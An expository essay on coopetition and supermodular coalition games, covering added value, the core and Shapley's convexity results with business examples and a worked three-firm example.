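# Coopetition and supermodular coalition games: how rivals share a surplus that grows with membership

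## Competing and cooperating at once, described as a coalition game

Coopetition means competing and cooperating with the same parties at the same time. For instance, the carmakers PSA Peugeot Citroën and Toyota shared the components of a small city car, then sold competing versions of it as the Peugeot 107, the Citroën C1 and the Toyota Aygo. Rivals who work together in this way usually earn more than they would apart, and they then have to settle how to divide the extra. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together, describes this situation by listing how much each possible group could earn if it acted as one.

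The State, the local daily in Columbia, South Carolina, both competed and cooperated with the national paper USA Today. It was losing market share to USA Today, so it cut its price, added colour and ran more local news to defend its share of the existing market. Its spare printing capacity was what helped, according to Nalebuff and Brandenburger (1997) in *Co-opetition*. The State's Sunday edition needed 50 percent more printing capacity than its weekday edition, so some of its presses stood idle for most of the week. USA Today had no weekend edition, so The State began to print it on those presses on weekdays. The two papers still compete for readers and advertisers, and they also have to agree on a price for the printing.

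Ray Noorda popularized the word while running Novell, whose program Netware linked desktop computers into networks. Fisher (1992) reported in *Preaching Love Thy Competitor*, a New York Times profile, that Noorda called the company's business philosophy "co-opetition". Much of it was necessity, since a network operating system is useless unless it works with other companies' machines and software. Novell also deliberately left gaps in its product line so that other firms would fill them and promote Netware along with their own add-ons. By 1992 it had 65 percent of the market for network operating systems. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft told Fisher that his company still sold "aggressively against Novell", but that Windows had to run well on Netware because both firms' customers would insist on it.

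The idea of coopetition appears in a 1913 book on advertising, which describes oyster dealers under orders to cooperate for the good of their common system while competing for customers in the same city. The word appears in 1937, when the Los Angeles Times ran an item headed "Co-opetition". The Independent's obituary, *Ray Noorda*, nevertheless credits Noorda with the concept, and the word-history site World Wide Words credits him with the word.

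### Creating value and capturing it

In 1996 Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff, game theorists then at the business schools of Harvard and Yale, published a book with Noorda's word as its title. They describe business as cooperation in creating a pie and competition in dividing it, with both going on at once. A firm can compete so hard that there is nothing left to divide. Their example is the US airline industry, which lost more in the price wars of 1990–93 than it had made in its entire history. A firm can also help create a pie and get none of it.

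Their favourite example is Intel and Microsoft. Faster chips make Microsoft's software more valuable and better software raises demand for chips, so they call the two firms complementors, the opposite of competitors. The firms' interests still diverge because, as Nalebuff explained in a 2008 interview with Big Think, each wants the other's product to be cheap so that more computers sell. If Intel and Microsoft agreed on prices, they would lower them, whereas Coke and Pepsi would raise theirs.

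The idea also applies beyond firms. Brandenburger and Nalebuff (2021), in *How Your Enemy Will Help You*, use the space race as an example. John F. Kennedy proposed a joint lunar mission to Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 and raised the idea again at the United Nations two years later, without success, but the United States and the Soviet Union flew a joint mission in 1975.

Brandenburger and Nalebuff use a player's *added value* to judge how much of the pie it can expect to capture. *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, published in strategy+business, defines this as the total value created with the player in the game, minus the total value created without it. The definition focuses on what everyone else would lose if a firm left, rather than what the firm could earn by itself. For example, laptop screens need glass, so glass as such has an enormous added value. But several companies make it,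 and a computer maker that lost one supplier would turn to another. The added value of any single glassmaker is therefore pennies per computer, reflecting small differences in cost. A glassmaker whose product broke slightly less often could have an added value of dollars per computer, since a broken screen ruins the whole machine. *Value-Based Business Strategy* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 1996) makes the general point that a firm needs some asymmetry between itself and other firms to have a positive added value.

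Under free competition, a player can get no more than its added value. If it demands more, the others are left with less than they could create without it. They would do better to exclude it and share what they can make by themselves, so the demand fails. This assumes that the others can find one another, agree, and regroup without effort or expense. Where they cannot, a player may get more than its added value.

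Barbara Presley Noble's review of *Co-opetition* in strategy+business describes a card game that Brandenburger uses to teach the point at Harvard. The professor keeps the 26 black cards of a deck and gives one red card to each of 26 students. The dean pays $100 for every pair of one red and one black card. The students can't bargain as a group, so each has to make a separate deal with the professor. All 26 pairs are worth $2,600. If one student walks out, one pair is lost, so each student has an added value of $100. The professor has an added value of $2,600, because there are no pairs without the black cards. Neither side has an advantage in any single deal, and Noble expects the money to be split evenly.

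With three black cards removed, the professor and the 26 students can make only 23 pairs. If one student walks out, the professor can still complete all 23 with the others, so each student's added value drops from $100 to zero. The professor's added value is now $2,300, the total value of the remaining pairs. An even split of the full deck would have given the professor $1,300, so removing three cards reduces the group's total by $300 but could raise the professor's share by as much as $1,000. In a real classroom the students would probably still get something, and Noble says only that the balance of power tips towards the holder of the black cards.

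Noble complains that the book doesn't really make clear "what distinguishes game theory from good business sense". That seems fair for many of the book's stories, but the card game is a partial answer. The calculation shows that a shortage of three cards in 26 eliminates the students' added value, whereas common sense would predict only that it weakens them somewhat.

### The vocabulary of coalition games

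The same calculation works for any situation that can be described in the following standard terms, taken from *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007). The *players* are a finite set N of people, firms, states or anything else that can make agreements and receive payoffs. Any non-empty group of players, including a single player alone, is a *coalition*, and the *grand coalition* is all of N. Each coalition S has a *worth*, v(S), which is the total payoff its members can secure by acting together. The function v is called the *characteristic function*, and N and v together define the game. Three players can form seven coalitions, so seven numbers describe a three-player game completely, while a ten-player game requires 1,023.

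This model relies on two assumptions. The first is *transferable payoff*, meaning that players can pass something like money to one another at a rate of one to one, so a coalition can divide its worth in any way. This is why a single number is enough to describe each coalition. The assumption suits firms that can pay each other fees, but less well when part of the gain is something like reputation, which one partner cannot hand over to the other.

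The second assumption is that agreements are *binding*. Once the members of a coalition have agreed on what to do and how to share the proceeds, nobody can back out. In non-cooperative game theory, the other branch, players can reach an agreement only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each of them will want to keep it when the time comes. The names of the two branches mislead many readers. Brandenburger and Stuart (2004), in *Biform Games*, call them "perhaps unfortunate", because cooperative theory can also analyse competition. The players cooperate in the sense that they can sign binding contracts, but they can still compete over the terms.

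Two more terms are needed. The *surplus* of a coalition is its worth minus the sum of what its members would earn alone. A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the amount by which the coalition's worth rises when the player joins. Added value is then the marginal contribution to the largest possible group, everyone else:

added value of player i = v(N) − v(N without i)

This brief description leaves out a good deal, including how agreements are enforced. Suppose that USA Today gave up its other printing arrangements in the region after moving its printing to The State's presses. The State could then threaten to stop printing the paper unless it received a higher fee. A long-term contract and a court that upholds it would deal with the threat, but the model includes neither and assumes that the enforcement problem is already solved.

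A coalition game also takes the worths as given. Serrano calls the approach a reduced form because it does not explain which choices by the members produce a given payoff. For the two newspapers, someone would have to estimate the printing costs saved and the readers The State would lose if local printing made USA Today a stronger rival in Columbia. The parties may disagree about these estimates, which also depend on earlier decisions, such as how many presses to buy. The worth of a coalition must also be independent of what outsiders do. Serrano notes the implicit assumption that players outside a coalition cannot prevent it from achieving its payoff. This assumption is doubtful for rivals in one market, where a merger of two firms usually changes the profits of the third.

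The game also has no bargaining procedure, so nobody moves first, posts a price or makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Brandenburger and Stuart count this as an advantage, since any power a player has must then come from what the coalitions are worth, not from the rules of negotiation. But it also means the theory often narrows down the possible divisions without picking one.

### Three firms

*A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives a small example that combines these ideas. We can treat its three players as firms and its numbers as profits in millions. Alone, firm 1 earns 25, firm 2 earns 15 and firm 3 earns 20. The worth of all three together is a variable, z.

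| Coalition | Worth | Sum of separate earnings | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms 1 and 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | 69 | 45 | 24 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | 66 | 35 | 31 |
| All three | z | 60 | z − 60 |

Firms 1 and 2 earn the same as a pair as they do apart, but each gains a good deal from working with firm 3. If the grand coalition's total, z, is below 91, the three firms would earn more by splitting up, because firms 2 and 3 could earn 66 as a pair and firm 1 could earn 25 alone, for a total of 91. Let z be 115, so that the three firms have a surplus of 55. Dehez and Pacini show that this is the lowest total at which the game is supermodular, which means that a firm's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins gets larger.

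The added values at z = 115 are:

- firm 1: 115 − 66 = 49
- firm 2: 115 − 69 = 46
- firm 3: 115 − 40 = 75

Firm 1's added value is what all three firms earn together minus the 66 that firms 2 and 3 could earn as a pair. Subtracting only the 15 and 20 that they earn alone would let firm 1 claim to add 80. Brandenburger and Nalebuff warn against this mistake when they compare added value with the "Batna" of the negotiation literature, a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement. With two parties, one side's added value is the total minus the other side's Batna, but with three or more, the relevant alternative is what the remaining players could earn as a group.

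The three added values sum to 170, but there is only 115 to share. The firms therefore cannot all collect their added value, even though each can truthfully say that the others would lose that much if it left. The three figures overlap, because each firm's added value includes all of the profit that exists only when all three cooperate. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case, in which the grand coalition is worth 1 and every smaller coalition is worth nothing. Each player then has an added value of 1, however many players there are.

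Sometimes the added values sum to exactly the worth of the grand coalition. Brandenburger and Stuart prove that if they do, and if some division exists that no group can improve on by leaving, then there is only one such division, and it gives each player exactly its added value. The set of such divisions is called the core. The card game with three cards missing is an example. The professor's added value of $2,300 and the students' zeros sum to the game's total worth, so competition leaves the players nothing to negotiate.

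The three firms, by contrast, have to bargain over a range of possible divisions. If firm 3 took its full added value of 75, the other two would have 40 between them, which is what they earn with no agreement. If firm 1 took its full 49, firms 2 and 3 would be left with the 66 they could earn as a pair. A higher total does not make the competing claims easier to satisfy. Each extra unit of z adds one unit to the money available and one unit to each firm's added value, so the combined claims rise by three. They exceed the total by 7 at z = 91, by 55 at z = 115, and by 225 at z = 200.

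## When each new member adds more than the last

In the three-firm example, the firms no longer gain by splitting up once the grand coalition is worth 91, but the game becomes supermodular only at 115. The thresholds differ because "the surplus grows with membership" can describe several conditions, of which supermodularity is the strictest.

### From monotone to supermodular

In the weakest sense, a surplus grows with membership if the game is *monotone*, meaning that a coalition's worth never falls when someone joins. A game can be monotone even if a newcomer who could earn a million dollars alone adds only one dollar to the group.

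In a *superadditive* game, two coalitions with no member in common are worth at least as much merged as apart. If S ∪ T (the union of S and T) stands for everyone who belongs to either coalition, the condition is:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T), if S and T have no member in common

When T is a single player, superadditivity means a newcomer adds at least what it would have earned alone, so the surplus never falls as players join one by one. Superadditivity also covers mergers of whole groups, which can reduce the total surplus even when adding a single player never does. Suppose there are four firms and any group of two or more has a surplus of 1. The surplus never falls when a single firm joins, but two separate pairs have a total surplus of 2, which would fall to 1 if they merged.

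In a *supermodular* game, a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. Lloyd Shapley called these games convex in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965). The name makes most sense when a coalition's worth depends only on its size, because a graph of worth against size then never gets less steep, like a convex curve.

Three small games separate the properties:

| Game | Worth of 1, 2 and 3 members | What each member adds in turn | Strongest property |
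|---|---|---|---|
| Worth equals the square root of membership | 1, 1.41, 1.73 | 1, 0.41, 0.32 | Monotone |
| One job that any two of three players can do | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Superadditive |
| One unit for each pair of members | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | Supermodular |

In the square-root game, the total rises with every member, but two players earn a total of 2 separately and only 1.41 together. The surplus is −0.59 for two members and −1.27 for three, so the surplus can shrink even as the total grows.

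In the job game, merging two coalitions never reduces their total value, because they can't both have the two members needed to do the job. But a player who adds 1 by joining a single partner adds nothing by joining a pair that can already do the job. In the pairs game, a newcomer forms a pair with each existing member, so it adds 1 to a coalition of one, 2 to a coalition of two, and so on.

Every supermodular game is superadditive, and every superadditive game is monotone as long as no player would make a loss alone. With only two players, superadditivity and supermodularity are equivalent, as Andreescu and Šunić (2009) note in *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games*. Both require each player to add at least as much when joining the other player as when joining nobody. With three or more players, a game can be superadditive without being supermodular.

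A "larger" coalition here means one that contains every member of the smaller coalition and at least one other. Suppose firm A earns an extra 5 with firm B and nothing extra with C or D. A then adds 5 to B alone but nothing to C and D together, even though they are the bigger group. This is consistent with supermodularity, which only requires that A still add at least 5 once C or D has joined B.

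### Counting shared members once

The usual definition of supermodularity is an inequality that covers any two coalitions, including ones that overlap:

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

The intersection, S ∩ T, consists of the members that S and T share. If they share none, its worth is zero and the inequality is just superadditivity. If they do share members, the right-hand side counts those members twice while the union counts them once, and the intersection term corrects for this. For example, suppose every player adds exactly 1 to any coalition. Players 1 and 2 are worth 2, players 2 and 3 are worth 2, and all three are worth 3. The two pairs' worths sum to 4 because player 2 is in both. Adding player 2's own worth of 1 to the left-hand side makes the two sides equal.

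The supermodularity inequality holds exactly when each player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller coalition within it. Oyama's lecture notes *Cores of Convex Games* (2023) give a short proof of both directions.

Start with the inequality. Take a coalition T, a smaller coalition S inside it, and a player i who belongs to neither. Apply the inequality to the coalitions S ∪ {i} and T. Their union is T ∪ {i}, and they share exactly the members of S, so

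v(T ∪ {i}) + v(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) + v(T)

Subtracting v(S) and v(T) from both sides gives

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The left-hand side is what player i adds to the large coalition, and the right-hand side is what it adds to the small one.

For the other direction, assume that marginal contributions never fall, and take any two coalitions S and T. Line up the members of S who are not in T. Adding them one at a time to S ∩ T builds up S, and adding them in the same order to T builds up S ∪ T. At each step, the newcomer to T joins a coalition that contains the corresponding one in the other sequence, so it adds at least as much. Summing over all the steps gives

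v(S ∪ T) − v(T) ≥ v(S) − v(S ∩ T)

which is the original inequality with its terms rearranged.

Oyama also lists a shorter test. For any two players i and j, and any coalition without them, i must add at least as much when j has already joined as when j has not. This is enough because a coalition can only grow one player at a time. With ten players, the test takes 11,520 comparisons (45 pairs of players, times 256 coalitions of the other eight). Applying the supermodular inequality to every two coalitions where neither contains the other would take 465,751.

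The equivalence relies on each worth being a known number. In *Convexity in Stochastic Cooperative Situations*, Timmer, Borm and Tijs study players who share uncertain payoffs, such as a pianist and a violinist who split the tips from playing together at a hotel. The players can divide a random payoff in any proportions, but they can't also pay each other fixed sums. Here, if the contributions of whole groups rise with the size of the coalition, so do those of single players, but the reverse isn't always true.

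### The gap between 91 and 115

As before, the three firms earn 25, 15 and 20 alone, and as pairs they earn 40 (firms 1 and 2), 69 (firms 1 and 3) and 66 (firms 2 and 3). No pair earns less than its members would apart, so superadditivity depends only on whether the grand coalition's worth, z, is at least as high as the total from every possible split. The split that leaves firm 1 alone yields 91, while leaving firm 2 or firm 3 alone yields only 84 or 60. The game is therefore superadditive if z is at least 91. Supermodularity also requires comparing pairs that overlap. Any two different pairs have one firm in common, whose separate earnings go on the left-hand side:

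- pairs that share firm 1: z + 25 ≥ 40 + 69, so z ≥ 84
- pairs that share firm 2: z + 15 ≥ 40 + 66, so z ≥ 91
- pairs that share firm 3: z + 20 ≥ 69 + 66, so z ≥ 115

Firm 3 sets the highest threshold because it is in both of the profitable pairs. If z is 100, firm 1 adds 49 to firm 3 alone (69 − 20) but only 34 to firms 2 and 3 together (100 − 66). The three firms still earn more together than under any split, the best of which yields 91. But firms 1 and 2 are partial substitutes as partners for firm 3, so each adds less once the other has joined. When z is 115, firm 1 adds 49 in both cases.

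Dehez and Pacini prove a shortcut for three players: a superadditive game is supermodular exactly when the two largest pair surpluses sum to no more than the grand coalition's surplus. Here the two largest are 24 and 31, so the grand coalition's surplus, z − 60, must be at least 55, and z must again be at least 115.

Working with surpluses instead of worths doesn't change whether a game is supermodular. Subtracting what each player would earn alone lowers that player's marginal contribution by the same amount in every coalition, so a contribution that rose before still rises by as much. In a supermodular game, each player's contribution to the surplus therefore never shrinks as the coalition grows. Studený and Kroupa (2014) use the same subtraction in *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* to put games into a standard form.

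### Links and shared costs

The simplest source of supermodularity is links between members. Suppose each pair of members generates some value by working together, on top of what they earn alone, and nothing else affects the total. A newcomer adds its own earnings plus the value of its links to everyone already there. The more members there are, the more links it forms. Member j's presence changes what member i adds by exactly the value of their link, so such a game is supermodular if and only if no link has a negative value.

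The three firms form a game of this kind when z is 115. The link between firms 1 and 3 is worth 24 and the link between firms 2 and 3 is worth 31, and together they make up the whole surplus of 55. Firm 3 can have both partnerships at full value when z is 115, but when z is 100, having both at once reduces their combined value by 15.

A negative link means that two members duplicate or obstruct each other. This can happen between competitors, and also between owners of data, since a new dataset may largely repeat what the pool already contains.

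A fixed cost that a coalition pays only once has a similar effect. Suppose several newspapers each need a $10 million printing plant, and one plant could print all of them. Two papers save $10 million by sharing a plant, three save $20 million, and four save $30 million. The first member adds no savings, and each later one adds $10 million. The game is supermodular, although the contributions stop rising after the second member.

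This depends on the plant having enough capacity. If it can print only two papers, three papers need two plants and save 10 million, the same as two papers would. Four papers also need two plants and save 20 million. The four members therefore add 0, 10, 0 and 10 million in turn. Merging still never loses money, so the game remains superadditive, but it is no longer supermodular. The State's idle weekday presses could print USA Today, but presumably not every other paper that might have wanted them.

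### Complementary activities

So far, each coalition's worth has come from fixed links and costs. A real coalition also has to decide what to do, and a larger one may decide differently. Suppose the members of a coalition build a shared database. An investment of x costs the coalition x² in total and brings each member 2x. If the investment is fixed at 1, coalitions of one, two and three members are worth 1, 3 and 5, so each member after the first adds 2.

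If the coalition can choose its investment x, it does best to set x equal to its number of members. A coalition of one invests 1 and earns 1, a coalition of two invests 2 and earns 4, and a coalition of three invests 3 and earns 9. The first member now adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. Each newcomer benefits from the database and also makes it worthwhile to invest more, which benefits all the existing members.

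Donald Topkis, who developed much of the mathematics of complementarity, wrote about coalition games of this type in *Activity optimization games with complementarity* (1987). The general result requires two kinds of complementarity, which Yildiz distinguishes in the lecture slides *Supermodularity*. Doing more of one activity must not prevent the coalition from doing more of another, and must not make the other less profitable.

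To state the result, let a *plan* x give the level of every activity, and let f(x, S) be the profit of coalition S if it follows plan x. The coalition picks its best plan, so its worth v(S) is the highest value of f(x, S) over all the plans available to it. Suppose that f is supermodular in plans and membership taken together. This means that:

- more of one activity never lowers the return on another
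- an extra member never lowers the return on any activity
- for a given plan, an extra member never lowers what another member adds

Then v is supermodular as well. In other words, maximising over complementary choices preserves supermodularity.

Oyama (2023), in *Lattices and Supermodularity*, proves this in a few lines. Let x be the best plan for coalition S and y the best plan for coalition T. Construct a *high* plan by taking the larger of the two levels for every activity, and a *low* plan by taking the smaller. Give the high plan to S ∪ T and the low plan to S ∩ T. Then:

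v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T)
≥ f(high, S ∪ T) + f(low, S ∩ T)
≥ f(x, S) + f(y, T)
= v(S) + v(T)

The first inequality holds because the two coalitions could choose these plans, so their best plans are at least as profitable. The second follows from the supermodularity of f. The last line holds because x and y are the best plans for S and T.

The proof fails if S ∪ T can't carry out the high plan, which can happen when the budget is fixed. If S would spend the whole budget on research and T would spend it on advertising, the high plan costs twice what is available. The pairs game and the job game also differ in whether the high plan is possible. In both, any two players can complete a project worth 1. In the pairs game, every pair can run its own project, so three players are worth 3 and the game is supermodular. In the job game, there is only one job to do, so one pair's project excludes the others.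 Three players are then worth only 1, and the game is superadditive but not supermodular.

The argument extends to decisions that a group makes repeatedly. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) treats problems in which each choice affects both the current payoff and the situation in the next period. If the payoffs, the available choices and the effect on the next period all satisfy the right complementarity conditions, the total value is supermodular. The proof iterates the one-period result, since adding the expected future value, maximising, and letting the number of periods grow without limit all preserve supermodularity.

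### Harsanyi dividends

Another way to see where a coalition's worth comes from is to break it down into the part that is new to each group. John Harsanyi's 1959 bargaining model is the source of these amounts, now known as *Harsanyi dividends*. A single player's dividend is what it earns alone. A pair's dividend is its worth minus the two solo dividends, which is the same as its surplus. For any larger group, the dividend is what remains after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

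d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(T) over every smaller group T inside S

A coalition's worth is then the sum of its own dividend and the dividends of all the smaller groups within it. The three firms have solo dividends of 25, 15 and 20, and the pairs have dividends of 0, 24 and 31, so the dividend of all three together is z − 115. When z is 100, this is −15, which offsets the overlap between firm 3's two partnerships. In the job game, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the group of three has a dividend of −2, because the pairs' dividends count the same job three times.

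If no group of two or more players has a negative dividend, the game is supermodular. When player i joins a coalition, it adds its own solo dividend and the dividend of every group made up of i and some of the existing members. If the coalition had extra members, i would add these same dividends plus those of the groups that include i and at least one extra member. None of the additional dividends is negative, so i's contribution can't fall.

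Nonnegative dividends are sufficient for a game to be supermodular, but not necessary. The first three players in Andreescu and Šunić's four-player example of a supermodular game show why. None of them earns anything alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 2, as are players 1 and 3, while players 2 and 3 are worth 1. All three together are worth 4. The pairs' dividends sum to 5, so the group of three has a dividend of −1. But no player's contribution falls as the group grows. Player 2, for instance, adds 2 whether joining player 1 alone or players 1 and 3 together.

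A game is supermodular exactly when, for every pair of players and every coalition containing both, the dividends of the groups within that coalition that include both players sum to at least zero. This sum is the amount by which one player's presence changes what the other adds. For players 2 and 3 it is 1 − 1 = 0, which just meets the requirement. A pair in a supermodular game therefore cannot have a negative dividend, but a larger group can if the dividends of smaller groups inside it offset it.

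With three players, non-negative dividends require the surpluses of all three pairs to sum to no more than the total surplus. Supermodularity requires this only of the two largest. Dehez and Pacini write that 20 percent of supermodular three-player games have non-negative dividends if all combinations of pair surpluses are equally likely. This seems to be a slip. If the pair surpluses are ranked by size and expressed as fractions of the total, the games with non-negative dividends fill a volume of 1/36 and, by the paper's own calculation, the supermodular games fill 1/24, so the correct share is two-thirds. Games with non-negative dividends make up 20 percent of all superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core, which fill a volume of 5/36.

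### The other kind of supermodular game

Economists also use the term "supermodular game" in non-cooperative game theory, where it means a game without coalitions or binding agreements. Each player chooses an action, such as a price or a level of effort, and a higher action by one player makes the others want to choose higher actions too. This property is called *strategic complementarity*.

Price competition between makers of similar products is a standard example in Oyama's notes. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each one's sales are 12, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If the rival charges 4, a firm earns most by also charging 4. If the rival charges 8, the firm's best price rises to 5, because it now sells more at any given price and so gains more from raising its price.

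Under standard technical conditions, a supermodular game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, a set of actions that no player wants to change alone. If it has several, one has the highest action for every player and another has the lowest. Without any agreement, players who start from their lowest actions and keep responding to one another will move up to the lowest equilibrium.

That equilibrium may be a poor one. Oyama gives a game in which two players each choose L or R. They get 4 each if both choose L and 3 each if both choose R. If they choose differently, the one who chose L gets nothing and the other gets 2. Both choosing L and both choosing R are equilibria, so the players can end up with only 3 each. In a coalition game, they could sign a binding agreement that both will choose L, and their worth as a pair would be 8.

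Strategic complementarity also depends on what counts as a higher action. When two firms choose how much to produce, more output by one usually makes the other want to produce less, which is the opposite of complementarity. Oyama points out that the game becomes supermodular if producing less counts as the higher action for one of the firms. This reversal no longer works with more than two firms. In coalition games, the order can't be chosen this way, because the larger coalition is always the one with the additional members.

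Supermodular coalition games and supermodular non-cooperative games share a name because they use the same inequality. The non-cooperative version replaces the union and intersection of two coalitions with the higher and lower of two sets of actions. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) traces the non-cooperative theory from papers that Topkis published in 1978 and 1979 to its later development for economics by Xavier Vives, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts.

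But neither property implies the other. The pairs game is a supermodular coalition game in which nobody chooses an action. The pricing game has strategic complementarity, but it doesn't determine what a single firm is worth as a coalition, because the firm's profit depends on its rival's price.

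## The core: divisions that no group can improve on by leaving

When the three firms earn 115 million together, they still have to agree on who gets what, and any firm or pair that dislikes the terms can leave. The *core* is the set of divisions that give no group a reason to do so. Let x(S) stand for the combined share of the members of coalition S. A division is in the core if

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S

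Under the first condition, the players share exactly what the grand coalition earns. Under the second, every coalition S gets at least its worth, v(S). A coalition that gets less can *block* the division, because its members could leave, earn v(S), and split it so that each is better off.

Serrano traces the idea of the core to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 about the "final settlements" of an economy. Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959. The core is defined by which agreements would survive if groups could form freely, not by any principle of fairness.

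With three firms, each pair gets at least its worth if the third firm gets no more than its added value. So a division is in the core if every firm gets at least what it would earn alone and at most its added value. Firm 1 must get between 25 and 49, firm 2 between 15 and 46, and firm 3 between 20 and 75. An equal split of about 38.3 each is in the core, and so are some very unequal splits.

### When every division is unstable

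Some games have no core divisions. One example is the job worth 1 that any two of three players can do. If the players agree on a third each, players 1 and 2 could leave, do the job themselves and take a half each. Player 3 would then have nothing, so it could offer 0.6 to player 2 and keep 0.4. Player 1, now left out, could offer player 3 more than 0.4, and so on.

No division ends this sequence. Each of the three pairs must get at least 1, so the pairs' shares must sum to at least 3. That sum counts every player twice, so the three players need at least 1.5 between them, but they have only 1.

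The third player adds nothing in this version of the game, but the core can be empty even when the third player adds value. If the third player's help raises the value of the job to 1.2, working together is strictly the best arrangement, since separate groups earn at most 1 in total. The core is still empty because 1.2 is less than 1.5. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, uses a game of this kind to show that superadditivity isn't enough for a stable division. At exactly 1.5, the core contains only the equal split. The game becomes supermodular when the value reaches 2.

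Ray also gives a quick test for games in which a coalition's worth depends only on its size. The core is non-empty exactly when no smaller coalition has a higher worth per member than the grand coalition. We can apply this to the newspapers that share $10 million printing plants, where each plant can print only two papers:

| Newspapers | Total saving ($ million) | Saving per paper ($ million) | Core |
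|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | Any split of the 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 | Empty |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | Only the equal split |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | Empty |

Merging never reduces the total saving here, but with three or five newspapers every division of it is unstable. If one plant could print any number of papers, the saving per paper would rise with each new member, and some division would be stable.

### Splitting time among coalitions

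A general test for a non-empty core comes from imagining that each player can divide one unit of time among the coalitions it belongs to. A coalition S that works for a fraction λ(S) of the time earns that fraction of its worth, and all its members must be present while it works. A schedule is feasible if, for every player, the fractions for the coalitions that include it sum to 1.

According to the *Bondareva–Shapley theorem*, a game has core divisions exactly when no feasible schedule earns more than v(N):

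the sum of λ(S) × v(S) over all coalitions ≤ v(N)

Game theorists call a game that passes this test *balanced*. Olga Bondareva published the theorem in Russian in 1963, and Shapley proved it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). In the job game, each pair can work half the time. Every player then works full time, and the three pairs together earn 1.5, more than the grand coalition's 1.

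One direction of the theorem is easy to prove, namely that if a core division exists, no feasible schedule can earn more than v(N). In a core division x, every coalition's share x(S) is at least its worth, so the sum of λ(S) × x(S) over all coalitions is at least what the schedule earns. Each player's fractions sum to 1, so that sum counts each player's share exactly once and equals v(N).

The other direction uses the duality theorem of linear programming, as *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (Madiman, 2008) explains. By duality, the smallest sum of money that could give every coalition at least its worth equals the earnings of the best schedule. If that amount is no more than v(N), the grand coalition has enough to do this.

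There are infinitely many schedules, but Ray notes that checking a finite list of them is enough. For three players, the list contains the ways to split into separate groups, plus the schedule in which each pair works half the time. The three firms earn (40 + 69 + 66) / 2 = 87.5 under the pairs' schedule and 91 under the best split. The core is therefore non-empty when z is at least 91, which is also when the game is superadditive. In the job game, the pairs' schedule earns more than any split, so superadditivity does not guarantee a non-empty core.

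Supermodularity rules out this kind of failure. With three players, the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} together earn at most as much as the grand coalition plus player 1 alone. Player 1 alone and the pair {2, 3} together earn at most as much as the grand coalition. Adding the two inequalities shows that the three pairs' worths sum to at most 2v(N), so if each pair works half the time, the pairs earn at most v(N) in total.

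### Paying each player what it adds

Shapley proved in the 1965 memorandum that every supermodular game has a non-empty core. The proof constructs a core division by having the players join in any order and paying each one its marginal contribution when it joins. Oyama calls the resulting list of payments a *marginal contribution vector*.

The players are numbered in the order in which they join. Player 1 gets v({1}), player 2 gets v({1, 2}) − v({1}), and so on. In the sum of these payments, every worth except the last, v(N), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the payments total exactly v(N), which is what the grand coalition earns.

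Now take any coalition S and consider its members in the order they joined. When each one joined, all the earlier members of S were already there, possibly with some outsiders. Since the game is supermodular, the new member added at least as much as it would have added to the earlier members of S alone, so its payment is at least that amount. If we sum these lower bounds over all the members of S, the terms cancel as before and leave v(S). So S gets at least v(S) and can't gain by leaving.

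For example, suppose firm 1 joins first, then firm 3, then firm 2, with z at 115. Firm 1 gets 25, firm 3 gets 69 − 25 = 44, and firm 2 gets 115 − 69 = 46. Without firm 1, firm 3 would earn 20 alone and firm 2 would add 46, for a total of 66. Firms 2 and 3 get 90 together under this division, so they can't gain by leaving as a pair.

The same procedure can fail if the game isn't supermodular. When z is 100 and the order is 3, 1, 2, firm 3 gets 20, firm 1 gets 49 and firm 2 gets 31. Firms 2 and 3 get 51 together but could earn 66 as a pair. Firm 1 gets the 49 it adds by joining firm 3 alone, but it would add only 34 by joining firms 2 and 3.

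Conversely, if the procedure gives a division in the core for every order, the game must be supermodular. Take any coalitions S and T. Let their shared members join first, then the rest of T, then the rest of S. After these three steps, the total payments are v(S ∩ T), v(T) and v(S ∪ T), respectively. The members of S joined in the first and third steps, so together they get v(S ∩ T) + v(S ∪ T) − v(T). Since the division is in the core, this is at least v(S), which is the supermodular inequality. Madiman calls the two directions together the Shapley–Ichiishi theorem.

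### The corners of the core

Three firms can join in six orders, which produce four different divisions when z is 115:

| Order of joining | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3 | 25 | 15 | 75 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 25 | 46 | 44 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 49 | 15 | 51 |
| 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1 | 49 | 46 | 20 |

These are the corners of the core. On a graph with firm 1's share on the horizontal axis and firm 2's on the vertical axis, the core is a rectangle 24 wide and 31 high, and firm 3 gets whatever remains. The sides equal the values of the two profitable links, because firms 1 and 3 can split their link's 24 in any way, and firms 2 and 3 can do the same with their 31, independently of the first split. Some orders give the same result because firms 1 and 2 have no link with each other, so when one joins right after the other, it doesn't matter which is first.

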